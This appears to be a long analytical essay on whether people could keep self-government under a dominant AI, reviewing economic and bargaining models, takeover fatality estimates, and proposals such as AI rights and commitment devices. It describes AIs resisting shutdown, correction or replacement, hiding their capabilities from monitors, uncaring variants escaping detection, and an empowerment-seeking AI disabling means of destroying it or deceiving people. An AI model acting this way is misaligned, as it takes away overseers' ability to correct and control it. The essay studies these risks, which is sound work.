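Real dictators have not always behaved as Olson's theory predicts. In a 2006 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Are stationary bandits better?*, the economist Tyler Cowen doubts that stationary bandits are much better than the roving kind. Olson treats stationary bandits as something like profit-maximisers, and Cowen gives Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips might fit the theory better, because it would have no reason to sacrifice output for ideology. But an AI whose goal concerned people themselves, such as remaking them in some way, might accept a large loss of output to achieve it.

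### Why the AI might limit itself

A taxing AI might also gain by limiting its own freedom to take what people produce. People who fear losing everything invest little. Suppose they produce 100 a year under this threat and the AI takes 40%. If they would produce 150 when confident that it would never take more than 35%, its revenue would rise from 40 to 52.5. Thompson suggests that the AI could commit to a fixed tax schedule, a cap on its share or a fair procedure before any seizure.

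This gives the AI a motive to bind itself but not a means. Olson says an absolute ruler's promises are never completely believable, because the ruler can overrule any judge who tries to enforce them. Olson knew of no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had respected their subjects' property. To be believed, a dominant AI would need to bind itself in a way it could not easily undo. It would have a motive to do so only while its revenue depended on people's willingness to invest, for example in years of training. If it needed only routine work that it could supervise closely, it would gain little from being trusted.

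### Payment in advance

In Thompson's fourth setting, the AI has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs compete for the same zinc and none can count on controlling it later. Such an AI has no reason to tax, since it will not be there to collect next year. But people decide how much to produce before it arrives, so it can take only the zinc they have already produced.

The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a study of west central Africa in the later nineteenth century. Armed caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled inland to obtain ivory, beeswax and wild rubber for export. They were often strong enough to rob the villages they visited. The villagers therefore kept few goods on hand and asked for payment in advance. The German traveller Paul Pogge reported that traders paid for tusks or rubber and then waited months or years for delivery.

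In Thompson's version, people produce only enough to live on, so robbing them is worth less to the AI than ignoring them. Let I be the value to the AI of ignoring them and E the value of buying the larger amount they could produce. The AI pays now but receives the zinc later, so the purchase is worth βE, where β is its discount factor between payment and delivery. It pays in advance if βE ≥ I, or

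β ≥ I/E.

If ignoring people is worth 30 to the AI and the zinc is worth 50, the AI pays as long as β is at least 0.6. Otherwise it leaves them alone at subsistence level. Even an AI with only one chance to steal has to wait for delivery, so the method fails if the AI is too impatient.

Two details in Leeson's account suggest that it would often fail for other reasons. Villagers took payment in things they soon used up, such as cloth, alcohol and tobacco, so the traders could not come back and seize it. An AI would likewise have to pay in something it could not take back, perhaps medical treatment. Credit also did little to stop traders who wanted slaves, because a village could leave rubber in the forest but could not make its people unavailable. Leeson finds few mentions of such credit before 1850 and many afterwards, when rubber, ivory and wax were replacing slaves in the trade. Withholding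 future work would not protect people from an AI that wanted things that already existed, such as their land or the power stations on it.

The price could also be very low. Thompson says that people are worse off in this setting than under a taxing AI, yet he gives them the same payoff from selling on credit as from ordinary trade, and a higher one than under taxation. Leeson gives better support for Thompson's pessimism, noting that a trader with no competitors could pay villagers barely more than they would have had without trading. But he also quotes a traveller who complained that villagers in one place had so much cloth from their constant trade with the coast that they refused to sell or asked more than his party could afford.

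### Alive and productive, but not self-governing

Thompson shows that a dominant AI might keep people alive and working, but his model does not address whether they would govern themselves. It represents the tax as a single number and leaves out who makes the laws or chooses the leaders. Korea paid tribute to a suzerain that sent no one to run its courts, but Thompson's AI could collect the same revenue while running people's courts itself.

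An encompassing interest may even give a ruler a reason to interfere. Olson began with a monarchist in a poor Italian village, who said that a king looks after his country as an owner looks after a house, fixing the wiring when it is wrong. Olson also compared the stationary bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. An AI that gained from every improvement in human productivity would have a motive to take over any school or court it could run better. Self-government would survive only where people ran their affairs more productively than the AI could, or where governing them directly used more resources than it yielded.

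Thompson accepts that his reasoning also covers slavery. A patient AI that owned people would give them food, health care and education if that raised the value of their work over time, and he thinks it would avoid torture to the extent that it lowered output. But slave-owners have often used violence because it made people work harder, so the AI's self-interest would protect people only from cruelty that was unprofitable.

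At the end of the paper, Thompson considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but it might harm them in passing, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could then pay it to stop, and that they would try harder to find a way to pay if the harm was greater. But however much they offered, the AI might not want anything they had.

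## A dominant AI that no longer needs people: Mohseni's model

Thompson's AI taxes people because it gains more from their work than it would from robbing them. Once machines can do that work, people need some other protection. In November 2026 the philosopher Aydin Mohseni proposed a model of what that protection could be. He tests the hope, which he finds among economists, legal scholars and the heads of AI companies, that people and AI will keep needing each other and so the relationship will stay good for both. Biologists call such a relationship a *mutualism*. He concludes that this mutualism would not survive large gains in AI capability unless the AI cared about people for their own sake.

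### Peaceful but worse off

Earlier work on bargaining between people and AI mostly compared peace with war. Mohseni instead compares the peaceful deal with the world before AI. A bargain guarantees each side only what it would get without a deal (its disagreement point), and the arrival of an AI can lower what people would get.

Suppose people's welfare was 100 before AI. If they refuse a deal, the AI outbids them for land and energy, and their welfare falls to 20. They should therefore accept an offer of 30. Nobody fights and both sides prefer the deal to no deal, but people are much worse off than if the AI had never existed. The nawab of Awadh was in a similar position in 1801, when he signed away half his territory to avoid losing all of it.

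### What people can withhold or threaten

In the model, people get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The example values below are not Mohseni's.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Productivity of resources in people's hands (1 before AI) | 10 |
| x_h | Share people need to be as well off as before AI | 0.1 |
| x̄ | Share that keeps people and their institutions productive | 0.2 |
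| κ | The AI's capability: its output from all the resources at full productivity | Varies |
| θ | The AI's independence: the fraction of its full productivity it keeps without people | 0 to 1 |
| γ | Cost people can impose if bargaining fails, as a fraction of κ | Varies |
| α | The AI's care: the weight it puts on people's welfare instead of its own goal | 0 to 1 |

People's welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is their share of the resources, so each addition to their share helps them less than the one before. Before AI, they had everything and s was 1, so their welfare was about 0.632, a baseline Mohseni calls b_H. When AI raises s to 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to reach that baseline, so x_h is 0.1.

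An AI that works without people can use all the resources, but it produces only θκ. If it gives people a share of at least x̄, it produces (1 − x)κ with what remains. An AI that doesn't care about people therefore gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ. For the deal to leave people better off than before, x must also be more than x_h. A deal that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

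In the example, the limit is 0.8. An AI that could produce 0.8κ alone would also produce 0.8κ after giving people the 0.2 they need to stay productive, so it would gain nothing from them. Capability cancels out of the condition, so whether an AI would have a reason to trade depends on how much it relies on people, not on how capable it is.

People can end up worse off well before θ reaches the limit, because the AI may be able to insist on giving them very little. Mohseni traces one path along which AI becomes more capable, more independent and better at bargaining. On this path, x_h is a third and x̄ is only 0.05, so the AI can keep people working for much less than they need to match their old welfare. Deals that would benefit both sides exist until θ is about 0.67, but people fall below their old welfare when θ is about 0.34. Mohseni also tried 16,384 combinations of values. A mutually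 beneficial deal was possible in 62% of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37%. These figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

Competition between AIs for human partners would raise people's share, but only up to 1 − θ. If the AIs were 95% independent, people would get at most 0.05, half the share they need in the example. Comparative advantage helps people only if what they add to the AI's output is worth more than the share they need.

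People might also protect themselves by threatening an AI that needed nothing from them. With θ at 1, the AI would accept a deal that left people better off than before only if γ were greater than x_h. In the example, people would have to be able to destroy more than a tenth of what the AI could produce. Vietnam had this kind of leverage when it inflicted enough losses on the Ming to end their rule. But γ is measured relative to the AI's capability, so the same amount of damage gives a lower γ as the AI becomes more capable. Damage worth 5 units is half the output of an AI with capability 10, but only 0.5% of the output of one with capability 1,000.

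Mohseni does not count a peace that rests only on threats as mutualism, because the AI would be better off without people. The AI would also have a reason to disarm them. Similarly, the Qing made Korea promise in 1637 to stop building fortifications.

### How much care would be enough

Suppose now that people have no leverage at all. To restore their former welfare, the AI must give them x_h, which costs it κx_h of its own output and produces human welfare of b_H. It weights its output by 1 − α and their welfare by α, so the gift can be worthwhile only if αb_H is at least (1 − α)κx_h. Rearranged, this gives Mohseni's bound:

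α ≥ κx_h / (κx_h + b_H).

| Capability (κ) | Least care needed if people need a tenth of the resources | Least care needed if the share they need shrinks as capability grows (x_h = 1/κ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

Meeting the bound may not be enough. If the AI has all the bargaining power and people need a tenth of the resources, its level of care must exceed 0.73 at a capability of 10 and 0.996 at a capability of 1,000.

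The individual numbers mean little because they depend on the units. Measuring the AI's output in units ten times larger would turn a capability of 1,000 into 100 and lower the bound from 0.99 to 0.94, with no change in the AI itself. The trend towards 1 holds in any units, but it depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals, which is that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would probably fit the premise, while one that wanted a million would not. Among his cases where the AI was strong in every respect, the median care required was 0.98 with insatiable goals and 0.51 without them.

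An AI might also care about the wrong thing, such as people's reported satisfaction. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.99 to a measure that reflects only a tenth of any change in people's real welfare. By Mohseni's formula, it would bargain like an AI that gave their real welfare a weight of about 0.91.

Welfare in the basic model covers only what people consume. One extension comes closer to self-government by letting people also value control, meaning the ability to correct the AI. If the AI has all the bargaining power and no amount of consumption makes up for losing all control, people are better off than before only if

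α ≥ ρḡ / (ρḡ + c).

Here ρ is the probability that people with full control would correct the AI, ḡ is how much the AI values its goal (from 0 to 1), and c is the weight people put on control. With ḡ at 1 and c at 0.5, the AI needs a care level of 0.17 if people would correct it one time in ten, and 0.5 if they would correct it half the time. So the more effective human oversight is, the more the AI must care to accept it. This requirement does not rise with capability, and it applies even if the AI's goals are modest. An AI that could easily feed everyone might still refuse to let people overrule it.

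### Selection among AIs

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so even an AI that cared enough might not stay in charge. Mohseni assumes that variants spread in proportion to the resources they keep. A variant that leaves a tenth of its resources to people then grows more slowly than one that leaves nothing, unless someone penalises the uncaring variant. It spreads if

σq < x_a,

where q is the chance that monitors detect it, σ is the fraction of its resources they then remove, and x_a is the share that caring variants leave to people. If monitors detect 30% of uncaring variants and remove half their resources, the expected loss is 15%, and a caring population that gives away 10% is safe. If detection falls to 15%, the expected loss is 7.5% and the uncaring variants take over.

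If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as uncaring variants multiply. With an initial detection rate of 30%, caring AIs do worse than uncaring ones once a third of the population is uncaring. Detection may also fail because a capable AI has a reason to seem weak. If people would shut down any AI they knew to be highly capable, and hiding is easy enough, both caring and uncaring AIs do better by hiding their abilities, so a failed honesty test would give no evidence about an AI's values.

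Having one very caring AI among many does not solve the problem. AIs that all cared somewhat about people would each prefer to leave supporting them to another AI. Those that did support people would grow more slowly, and Mohseni finds that people's share would eventually fall to x_h or below if even one AI with resources cared too little. This result depends on his growth assumption. Developers could make that assumption false by choosing which AI variants to keep, which Mohseni counts as a sanction and considers more like domestication than natural selection. This would work only while people remained able to make that choice.

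### Whoever controls the bottleneck

An AI also depends on some people more than others. Suppose three countries can each make the chips an AI needs. If one asks for a large share, the AI can buy from another, so they undercut each other until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. They could avoid this by bargaining together. Ragusa did well partly because few other cities could have supplied the same services. Wellesley's treaties stopped Indian princes from bargaining jointly with the East India Company.

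This matters for proposals to govern AI by controlling chips and data centres. Such control gives leverage only to the people who hold it. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on. This elite stays above its former welfare without any care from the AI until θ passes 0.92. Everyone else already needs care of 0.81 to keep their former welfare when θ is 0.5. Mohseni assumes that they bargain less effectively and would suffer more if talks failed, and these two assumptions account for the whole gap at θ = 0.5. Both assumptions seem reasonable for people who could easily be replaced. The elite's treatment of everyone else would then matter as much as the AI's, much as it did in countries that the United States ruled through a small allied group.

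### Four objections

Very unequal partners can live together for a long time, but Mohseni argues that in such cases the stronger one either still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside cells, have persisted in much larger hosts. However, a single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after acquiring another way to do the job. Most mitochondrial genes have also moved into the host's nucleus, which gives the host control. Farm animals have lived with people for thousands of years, and people in a similar position under an AI might survive, but only on the AI's terms.

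Another objection is that a rich economy could support people with a tiny fraction of its resources. Mohseni accepts that growth can reduce the care an AI needs. In the last column of the table, people need an ever smaller share of output, and the bound stops rising but never falls. The AI still gives up the same amount of output to support them, even as this becomes a smaller part of its total. Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that an AI capturing all the Sun's energy would lose less than a billionth of it by leaving enough light for Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault, then worth $170 billion, for $77, since being able to afford it gives Arnault no reason to pay.

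In a discussion below his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Matthew Barnett argues that AIs might leave people alone. Few people today have reason to attack hunter-gatherers, who do not stand in their way. He reasons that as people lost influence, harming them would become easier for AIs but also less useful. Mohseni agrees that people would keep their former welfare if the AI could get what it wanted without touching anything they had. But an AI with insatiable goals would want their land and energy. Being weak has often failed to protect hunter-gatherers when others wanted their land.

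A critic in the same discussion adds that a peaceful settlement can amount to extortion. An AI might offer not to release a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, then demand more five minutes later. Barnett replies that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, because AIs would create so much new wealth. He concedes that he has not fully defended this claim, and Mohseni's comparison with the world before AI puts it in doubt, because the new wealth need not go to people who have nothing to bargain with.

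The last objection is that law could protect people. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that they could live on income from property if everyone, including AIs, accepted the same law. Mohseni answers that an AI would respect property and contracts only while it would lose more than it gained by breaking them. If another AI enforced the law, people would depend on how much that AI cared about them. A rule built into the dominant AI itself would be a form of care.

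### Surviving without power

Some writers think an AI could keep people alive while caring about them far less than Mohseni's bound requires. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. He estimates that in the long run it would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. An AI willing to devote even a millionth of its resources to people could therefore easily keep them alive.

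Greenblatt and Mohseni mean different things by care. For Greenblatt, it is the fraction of its resources that an AI would spend on people, so a richer AI would spend more on them. In Mohseni's model, it is how much of its own output the AI would give up for a given gain in human welfare, and that amount does not change as the AI grows richer. People's prospects would depend on which kind of preference training produced. Mohseni also requires that people end up at least as well off as before, while Greenblatt requires only that they survive.

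Even by Greenblatt's estimates, slight care is poor protection. He gives about a 70% chance that an AI that had seized power would care a little about people and that this would be enough to stop its industry from killing most of them. Slight care could fail to protect people if the AI were impatient, were racing against other AIs, or never got round to such a minor priority. The takeover itself might also be violent. Overall, he expects about half of the people now alive to die after a takeover, with a 25% chance of extinction. A reader who accepted the structure of his argument put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%.

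Survivors might never regain any power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes *permanent disempowerment*, in which people may be numerous and prosperous but have lost all meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation and any realistic way to recover it. Their governments could keep their formal authority. Korea under the Qing was not disempowered in this sense, because it decided most of its own affairs. Partition did not permanently disempower Poland, which later recovered.

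The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* regards this as a likely future. A superintelligent AI would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. If it cared about people even as much as they might care about an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses, it could let them live very well. But it would keep almost all the matter and energy within reach, including some four billion galaxies. Providing food and medicine would use almost none of this, whereas sharing power would mean giving up resources it valued.

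One commenter replies that this outcome requires the AI's concern for people to fall in a narrow range, where it cares enough to keep them from dying out but not enough to give their opinions any weight. The range may be wider, since many people protect endangered animals without giving them a say in anything. The early years look more dangerous than the later ones, because an AI confined to Earth would compete with people for the land and energy they live on. An AI that cared only slightly might also store people as digital records until it was convenient to revive them, which few would regard as being left to govern themselves.

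### Where the comparison with states weakens

In the historical cases, self-government usually lasted because the stronger party needed something or would have found direct rule expensive. The first reason disappears if an AI needs nothing from people, and the second may disappear as governing becomes cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the money and labour that mass surveillance requires. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse to cooperate. A ruler with a loyal AI workforce would not need them, and strikes would have little effect. The Forethought report cites a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour and could eventually cost less than $1.

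Both works are about human rulers, but a dominant AI would have the same advantages. It would not depend on the kinds of soldiers and officials who gave the Indian princes and the Danubian principalities some protection. In the inequality for direct rule, the yearly cost of governing could fall close to zero.

The revenue from direct rule would also be close to zero if people produced nothing the AI wanted, so easy government alone would not give it a reason to take over, but security might. If watching everyone took almost no resources, even a small risk that people would build a rival AI could justify close supervision.

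Governing might not become so easy. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because AI agents may break the law or undermine the regime, and punishment doesn't deter them as it deters people. According to the paper, automation will also leave those states with more unemployed and resentful citizens. A dominant AI made up of many agents could also have trouble with disloyal ones, as Mohseni's uncaring variants suggest. That would help people only if some of those agents needed human allies.

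Automation could also weaken people's influence over their own governments. States have relied on citizens for labour, taxes and military service, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that this reliance helped make institutions more inclusive. A human government whose money and police came from an AI would have little reason to listen to its citizens. Those citizens could then have almost no say in how their country was run, even if the AI fully respected its internal autonomy.

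The size of the gap in strength is another difference, and it is why Goldstein leaves far stronger AI out of his theory of war. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that deals between people generally work when neither side can be sure of winning, and that an AI would probably keep a deal only until it was strong enough to take over.

They add that large imbalances of power between human groups have generally turned out badly for the weaker group. Korea under the Qing is an exception, and Bhutan has been one so far. But China and India mainly wanted quiet borders there and had little use for the land. Bengio and colleagues think an invasive species is a better comparison for AI, because companies design AI systems to do what people now do. On that view, the closest human cases are places where settlers wanted the land and had no need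 of the people on it, rather than tributary states.

States also had more in common with each other than people would have with an AI. Goldstein points out that enemies limit their wars by relying on obvious similarities, for example by sparing each other's cities or stopping at a border. An AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, so if it promised to spare people's, they would have no natural equivalent to promise in return. People could also give hostages, as King Injo did in 1637 when he sent two of his sons to reassure the Qing, but an AI that can copy itself has nothing similar to give.

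## Proposals for binding the stronger party to its promises

A dominant AI would have no hostages to give, so it would need some other way to back a promise to let people govern themselves. Recent proposals include legal rights for AIs, deposits that a party would forfeit by breaking its promise, and goals that give an AI a direct interest in human power. Most would require people to make the arrangement while they are still stronger than the AI and rely on it after the AI has overtaken them.

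### Three obstacles to a lasting peace

Goldstein, whose theory of war covers AIs of roughly human-level power, gives three reasons why people and such AIs might fail to reach a peaceful bargain or to limit a war.

People and the AI might disagree about who would win a war. Suppose a war over 100 would destroy 20. If both sides give the AI a 60% chance of winning, it expects 48 from fighting and people expect 32, which leaves room for a deal. But if the AI puts its chance at 80% while people put theirs at 60%, the AI will hold out for 64 and people for 48. These demands add up to 112, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. Goldstein expects this kind of disagreement because people and AIs have never fought a war to learn from, and a test score cannot be converted into a chance of victory. People who think of AI as a docile tool may also assume that they cannot lose. Goldstein recommends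 better measurement of AI abilities, war games, and AI systems that weigh evidence much as people do.

Shifts in power are harder to deal with, because some bargains cause them. A bargain over an off-switch weakens either the AI, if it accepts the switch, or people, if they give it up. A compromise that lets the AI improve itself a little also slightly strengthens its position in the next round of bargaining. Goldstein suggests capping the growth of AI abilities and stopping AIs from improving other AIs. These limits might keep an AI from becoming dominant, but they would not help people once an AI is already dominant.

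The third obstacle is the lack of *focal points*, Goldstein's term for shared stopping places in a war, such as borders. In his example, both sides get a payoff of 0.4 if they limit their war and 0.1 if neither does. A side that holds back alone gets 0, while its opponent gets 0.3, so each side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same. He suggests creating focal points by giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, or by publishing a "price list" that matches each human city with a group of data centres. A clear border would help people recognise that a dominant AI had broken its promise, but it would not give the AI a reason to keep its promise.

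Goldstein also suggests making AIs citizens of democratic states, since democracies have rarely fought one another. But AIs that could copy themselves might soon outnumber human voters, and humans would then lose their self-government without a war.

### Rights to trade and own property

Another of Goldstein's remedies is trade, which *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) develops into a legal proposal. The paper starts from present law, under which an AI belongs to the company that made it. If the AI shares only 40% of the company's goals, the company gains by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The AI can foresee this and has a reason to resist, which gives the company and the government more reason to shut it down. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each pair lists people's payoff first.

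| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| People attack | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each side gains by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein argue that several obvious legal remedies would fail. Threatening the AI with punishment adds little if it already expects people to shut it down. People cannot credibly promise to keep honouring a right not to be shut down as AI becomes more capable, and such a right benefits the AI only at people's expense. A contract not to destroy each other would also fail, because after a breach the injured party would no longer exist to sue.

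One proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations already can. An AI might sell people a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Courts could enforce a deal of that size, and both parties would gain from it. Suppose that peace allows trade worth 0.5 a year to each side, and that each year counts for 10% less than the one before. The trade is then worth 5 in total, which raises the value of mutual peace from 3 to 8 for each side, while betraying a peaceful partner still brings 4. Attacking is still the best response to an attack, so the two sides need some trust, but keeping the peace is the better choice if the other side is at least 20% likely to keep it too. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so the law could deter it from fraud or violence.

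The argument weakens as the AI grows stronger. If people have so little to sell that trade is worth only 0.05 a year to the AI, peace is worth 3.5 to it and betrayal 4. If trade keeps its original value but a successful attack would bring the AI 10, it again does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept a limit of this kind and, as Mohseni points out, set aside AIs that need nothing from people and would risk nothing by attacking them.

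People would be the stronger party when they granted these rights, much as the Mughal emperor was formally the East India Company's superior when he let it collect Bengal's taxes. But an AI that traded successfully could buy the chips and power stations that people would need to restrain it. The rights could therefore help make the AI the stronger party, and they would then have to remain effective after that reversal. Salib and Goldstein reply that where the rights affect an AI's behaviour at all, they should on average make people safer. They add that the law could punish AIs for gathering power. After a reversal, a human court could still order an AI to pay damages, but the AI would have no reason to comply unless it wanted to go on trading.

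### A social contract with AIs

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, proposes a broader settlement, which she calls a Synthetic Social Contract. She argues that AIs learn to hide their disagreements if they expect people to delete or retrain them for disagreeing, and that people cannot control a faster, more intelligent party forever. Under her contract, deleting an AI that qualified for protection would be a crime. The AI would own its weights (the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves) and the computing power it needed to exist. In return, it would pay taxes and be held responsible for breaking the law. Each side would gradually relax its precautions as the other proved trustworthy.

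Salib and Goldstein think protection from shutdown would not prevent conflict by itself. Sekatskaya considers it essential because she thinks an AI would seize power mainly because people can turn it off. She may be right about the motive, but the protection would also remove one of the few threats people can make. The right to computing power could harm people just as much if every copy of an AI counted as a separate owner. Sekatskaya leaves the question of how the law should tell copies apart for later debate.

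She gives several reasons why a superintelligent AI might stay loyal once it had its rights. One is that it might have come to identify with values that favour people and not want to lose them. In her example, a person who cares about babies would refuse a pill that would make them stop caring, even for a reward, and an AI might refuse to edit its own values for the same reason. This is a plausible account of how care could last, but it assumes that the AI already cares. It also leaves out competition from AI variants that care less and so keep more resources for themselves.

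Sekatskaya also expects AIs to police one another, because a takeover by one would threaten the rest. That would protect people only if the other AIs wanted people to keep governing themselves. European empires, for example, respected one another's colonies without giving the colonised the right to govern themselves.

Sekatskaya's last argument is that a war would disrupt the power grids and chip factories that AIs rely on. She grants that an advanced AI might eventually automate all physical work, but thinks it would still have no good reason to risk a conflict while peace was available. This argument has force if the AI is unsure of winning, but a dominant AI would be sure. Sekatskaya acknowledges that no contract can guarantee peace, but argues that hers is more promising than an endless contest over control.

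### Committing before the balance shifts

People may be able to stop an AI's development before it becomes dominant, and Mohseni models how they could use that power. After the first of the model's two periods, people can preserve the current deal by halting the move to more capable and independent AI. If they let the move go ahead, the two sides bargain again, with the AI in a stronger position.

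Suppose that people now get 60 and the AI gets 40. Further development would raise the total to 1,000, but by then the AI would give people only 50, so people do better by halting development. Yet both sides would do better still if development continued under a deal that gave people 100 and the AI 900. If the AI could bind itself to that deal in advance, people would let development continue. Mohseni proves that such a credible promise would prevent every halt that leaves both sides worse off than they could have been. He also finds that people have more reason to halt the more independent the AI will become and the better it will be at bargaining.

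A declining state in Fearon's model may have to start a war to avoid worse terms later, whereas people in Mohseni's model only have to stop building. But people would have to cooperate to stop. Sekatskaya doubts that rival states could enforce a permanent halt, and notes that a public call in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems did not lead to one. If the AI knows that some developer will always keep building, it has little reason to offer 100.

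The AI's promise also needs a means of enforcement, which Mohseni does not supply. He warns that it would have to bind a party that might later outthink whoever enforced it. Its terms would depend on which side was stronger during negotiations, so he advises building it while people can still call a halt. He also advises against basing a halt only on an AI's capabilities, since every capable AI would then have a reason to hide them. People would learn more about how long their leverage will last by measuring how much AI systems still need human labour, chips and power.

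### How a powerful state might reassure its rivals

States have faced a similar problem when trying to reassure weaker rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, imagine that the United States is about to acquire AI powerful enough to threaten other countries' survival. Those countries might attack first out of fear, so the United States would benefit from convincing them that it would hold back.

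Two problems affect almost every way of binding the stronger party. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country once AI has made it far richer and stronger (the *power-shift problem*). Intentions also change, because new leaders take office or because power alters the old ones, so even perfect knowledge of what a government wants now would not show what it will want later (the *type-shift problem*). Mohseni's two-period model avoids the type-shift problem by assuming that the AI cares about people equally in both periods. But retraining could change an AI's goals, or a new system could replace it, as India replaced Britain in dealing with the princes.

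Patell and Guest compare several kinds of commitment. One is a *sunk cost*, which a state pays now, whatever it does later. Suppose that an aggressive state would gain 100 by crushing its rivals once it had the means. It would spend 20 today to avoid a preventive attack, because it would still come out 80 ahead. Spending 20 therefore doesn't show that a state is peaceful. Costs due in later years have the same flaw if the state must pay them however it behaves.

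A state *ties its hands* by arranging to lose something if it breaks a promise. For example, it might publicly pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the pledge would damage its reputation. If an aggressive state stood to gain 100 by breaking its word and the damage came to 30, it would still gain 70. Patell and Guest doubt that voters would punish leaders for betraying a foreign adversary, particularly if their country gained from it. A state that no longer needed other countries might also not care what they thought of it.

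*Escrow* puts something valuable in the hands of a third party, which returns it only if the state keeps its promise. A deposit of 120 would outweigh a gain of 100 from breaking the promise. But the state could wait until it got the deposit back and then attack, or it could seize the deposit by force. Rapid economic growth could also make the deposit too small to matter. One solution Patell and Guest suggest is to keep a large number of AI chips in a country the state does not control. The state could use the chips remotely, so they could stay there indefinitely, and the host could destroy them if the state attacked anyone. Prized historical artefacts are another possible deposit, since they would not become more plentiful as the economy grew.

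*Automatic degradation* would destroy or lock some of the state's key assets as soon as a system detected that the state had launched a first strike. It resembles escrow, except that the penalty does not depend on a third party having the courage to impose it.

A *foreclosure guarantee* would remove the option of attacking. For example, the state might build only AIs that could not design decisive weapons or would refuse to. Other countries would have to verify this for every AI they knew about and check that there were no secret ones. Each AI would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked the same guarantee. Useful research could still lead to new weapons by accident. Patell and Guest warn that fixing principles this firmly could also preserve bad ones and prevent people from correcting dangerous AIs.

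Patell and Guest do not discuss promises made by an AI to people. The table extends their devices to that case.

| Device | What the AI might do | Who would enforce it | Would it bind a dominant AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Give people a large sum at the start | No one | No, because an AI that planned to betray them would pay too |
| Tied hands | Promise autonomy publicly to many human communities | Communities that could stop cooperating | Only while it needed their cooperation |
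| Escrow | Run partly on chips that people could destroy | Whoever guarded the chips | Only while it could neither seize nor replace them |
| Automatic degradation | Accept a system that would disable its data centres if it attacked | The system and the people maintaining it | Only while it could not disarm the system or move elsewhere |
| Foreclosure guarantee | Be unable or unwilling to take over human government | The AI's own design, and its successors' | Yes, if the guarantee survived every later change |

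Britain's promise to the Indian princes in 1858 is an example of tied hands. Escrow would weaken as an AI grew, because the chips within people's reach would become a smaller share of its computing power. People's threats also weaken as the AI grows in Mohseni's model. To keep escrow effective, the deposit would have to grow with the AI, but a dominant AI could refuse to add to it.

Patell and Guest think that restraint may be easier to demonstrate in practice than in their hardest case, because rival governments may doubt that AI can bring dominance and may need reassurance only until they catch up. People under a dominant AI would not doubt its dominance and could not expect to catch up, so they would need a promise that lasted much longer.

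### Giving an AI the goal of preserving human power

An AI whose goal was for people to have power would need less outside enforcement. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes such a goal. The AI tries to keep people able to achieve a wide range of things they might want, now and in the future, without trying to learn what they actually want.

The proposal measures a person's power in bits. In the simplest version, which ignores delays, the AI squares the person's chance of achieving each possible goal, adds the squares and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who is sure to achieve whichever of four goals they choose has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. If each attempt would succeed only half the time, the sum is 4 × 0.25 = 1, and the person has 0 bits. The measure therefore favours reliable choices over a long list of uncertain ones.

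The AI then combines everyone's power, giving the most weight to the people who have the least. At one setting of the formula, no increase in power for three people who each start with one bit can make up for a fourth person losing their only bit. This would discourage the AI from ruling through a favoured group to the detriment of everyone else, as the United States did in parts of the Caribbean basin.

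Heitzig and Potham show that, in a simple case, an AI whose goal is to increase people's power would choose to bind itself if it could. People can plan better when they know how the AI will respond, so a binding commitment increases their power. Thompson's taxing AI also has a motive to commit itself, but only because trust raises its revenue. Heitzig and Potham's AI would keep its motive even if people produced nothing it needed. That motive is a form of care by Mohseni's definition, and it is enforced only by the AI's own goal.

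The same goal could lead to behaviour that many people would dislike. In another of Heitzig and Potham's examples, the AI would usually let people pause it, unless they relied on it heavily or seemed too likely to pause or destroy it. It would usually disable any means of destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. It might deceive people about one another's intentions if false beliefs helped them cooperate. It might also make discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than it gave people. Their formal results come from very simple situations, and they call for independent researchers to look for ways the whole approach could fail.

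Their measure also does not guarantee self-government, because it adds up what individuals can achieve. A person might have thousands of careers, homes and friends to choose from but no say in the law. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that would count what groups can achieve together, which is closer to what Korea or Ragusa kept. Even then, the AI would decide how much power each group had and whether a pause would do people more harm than good.
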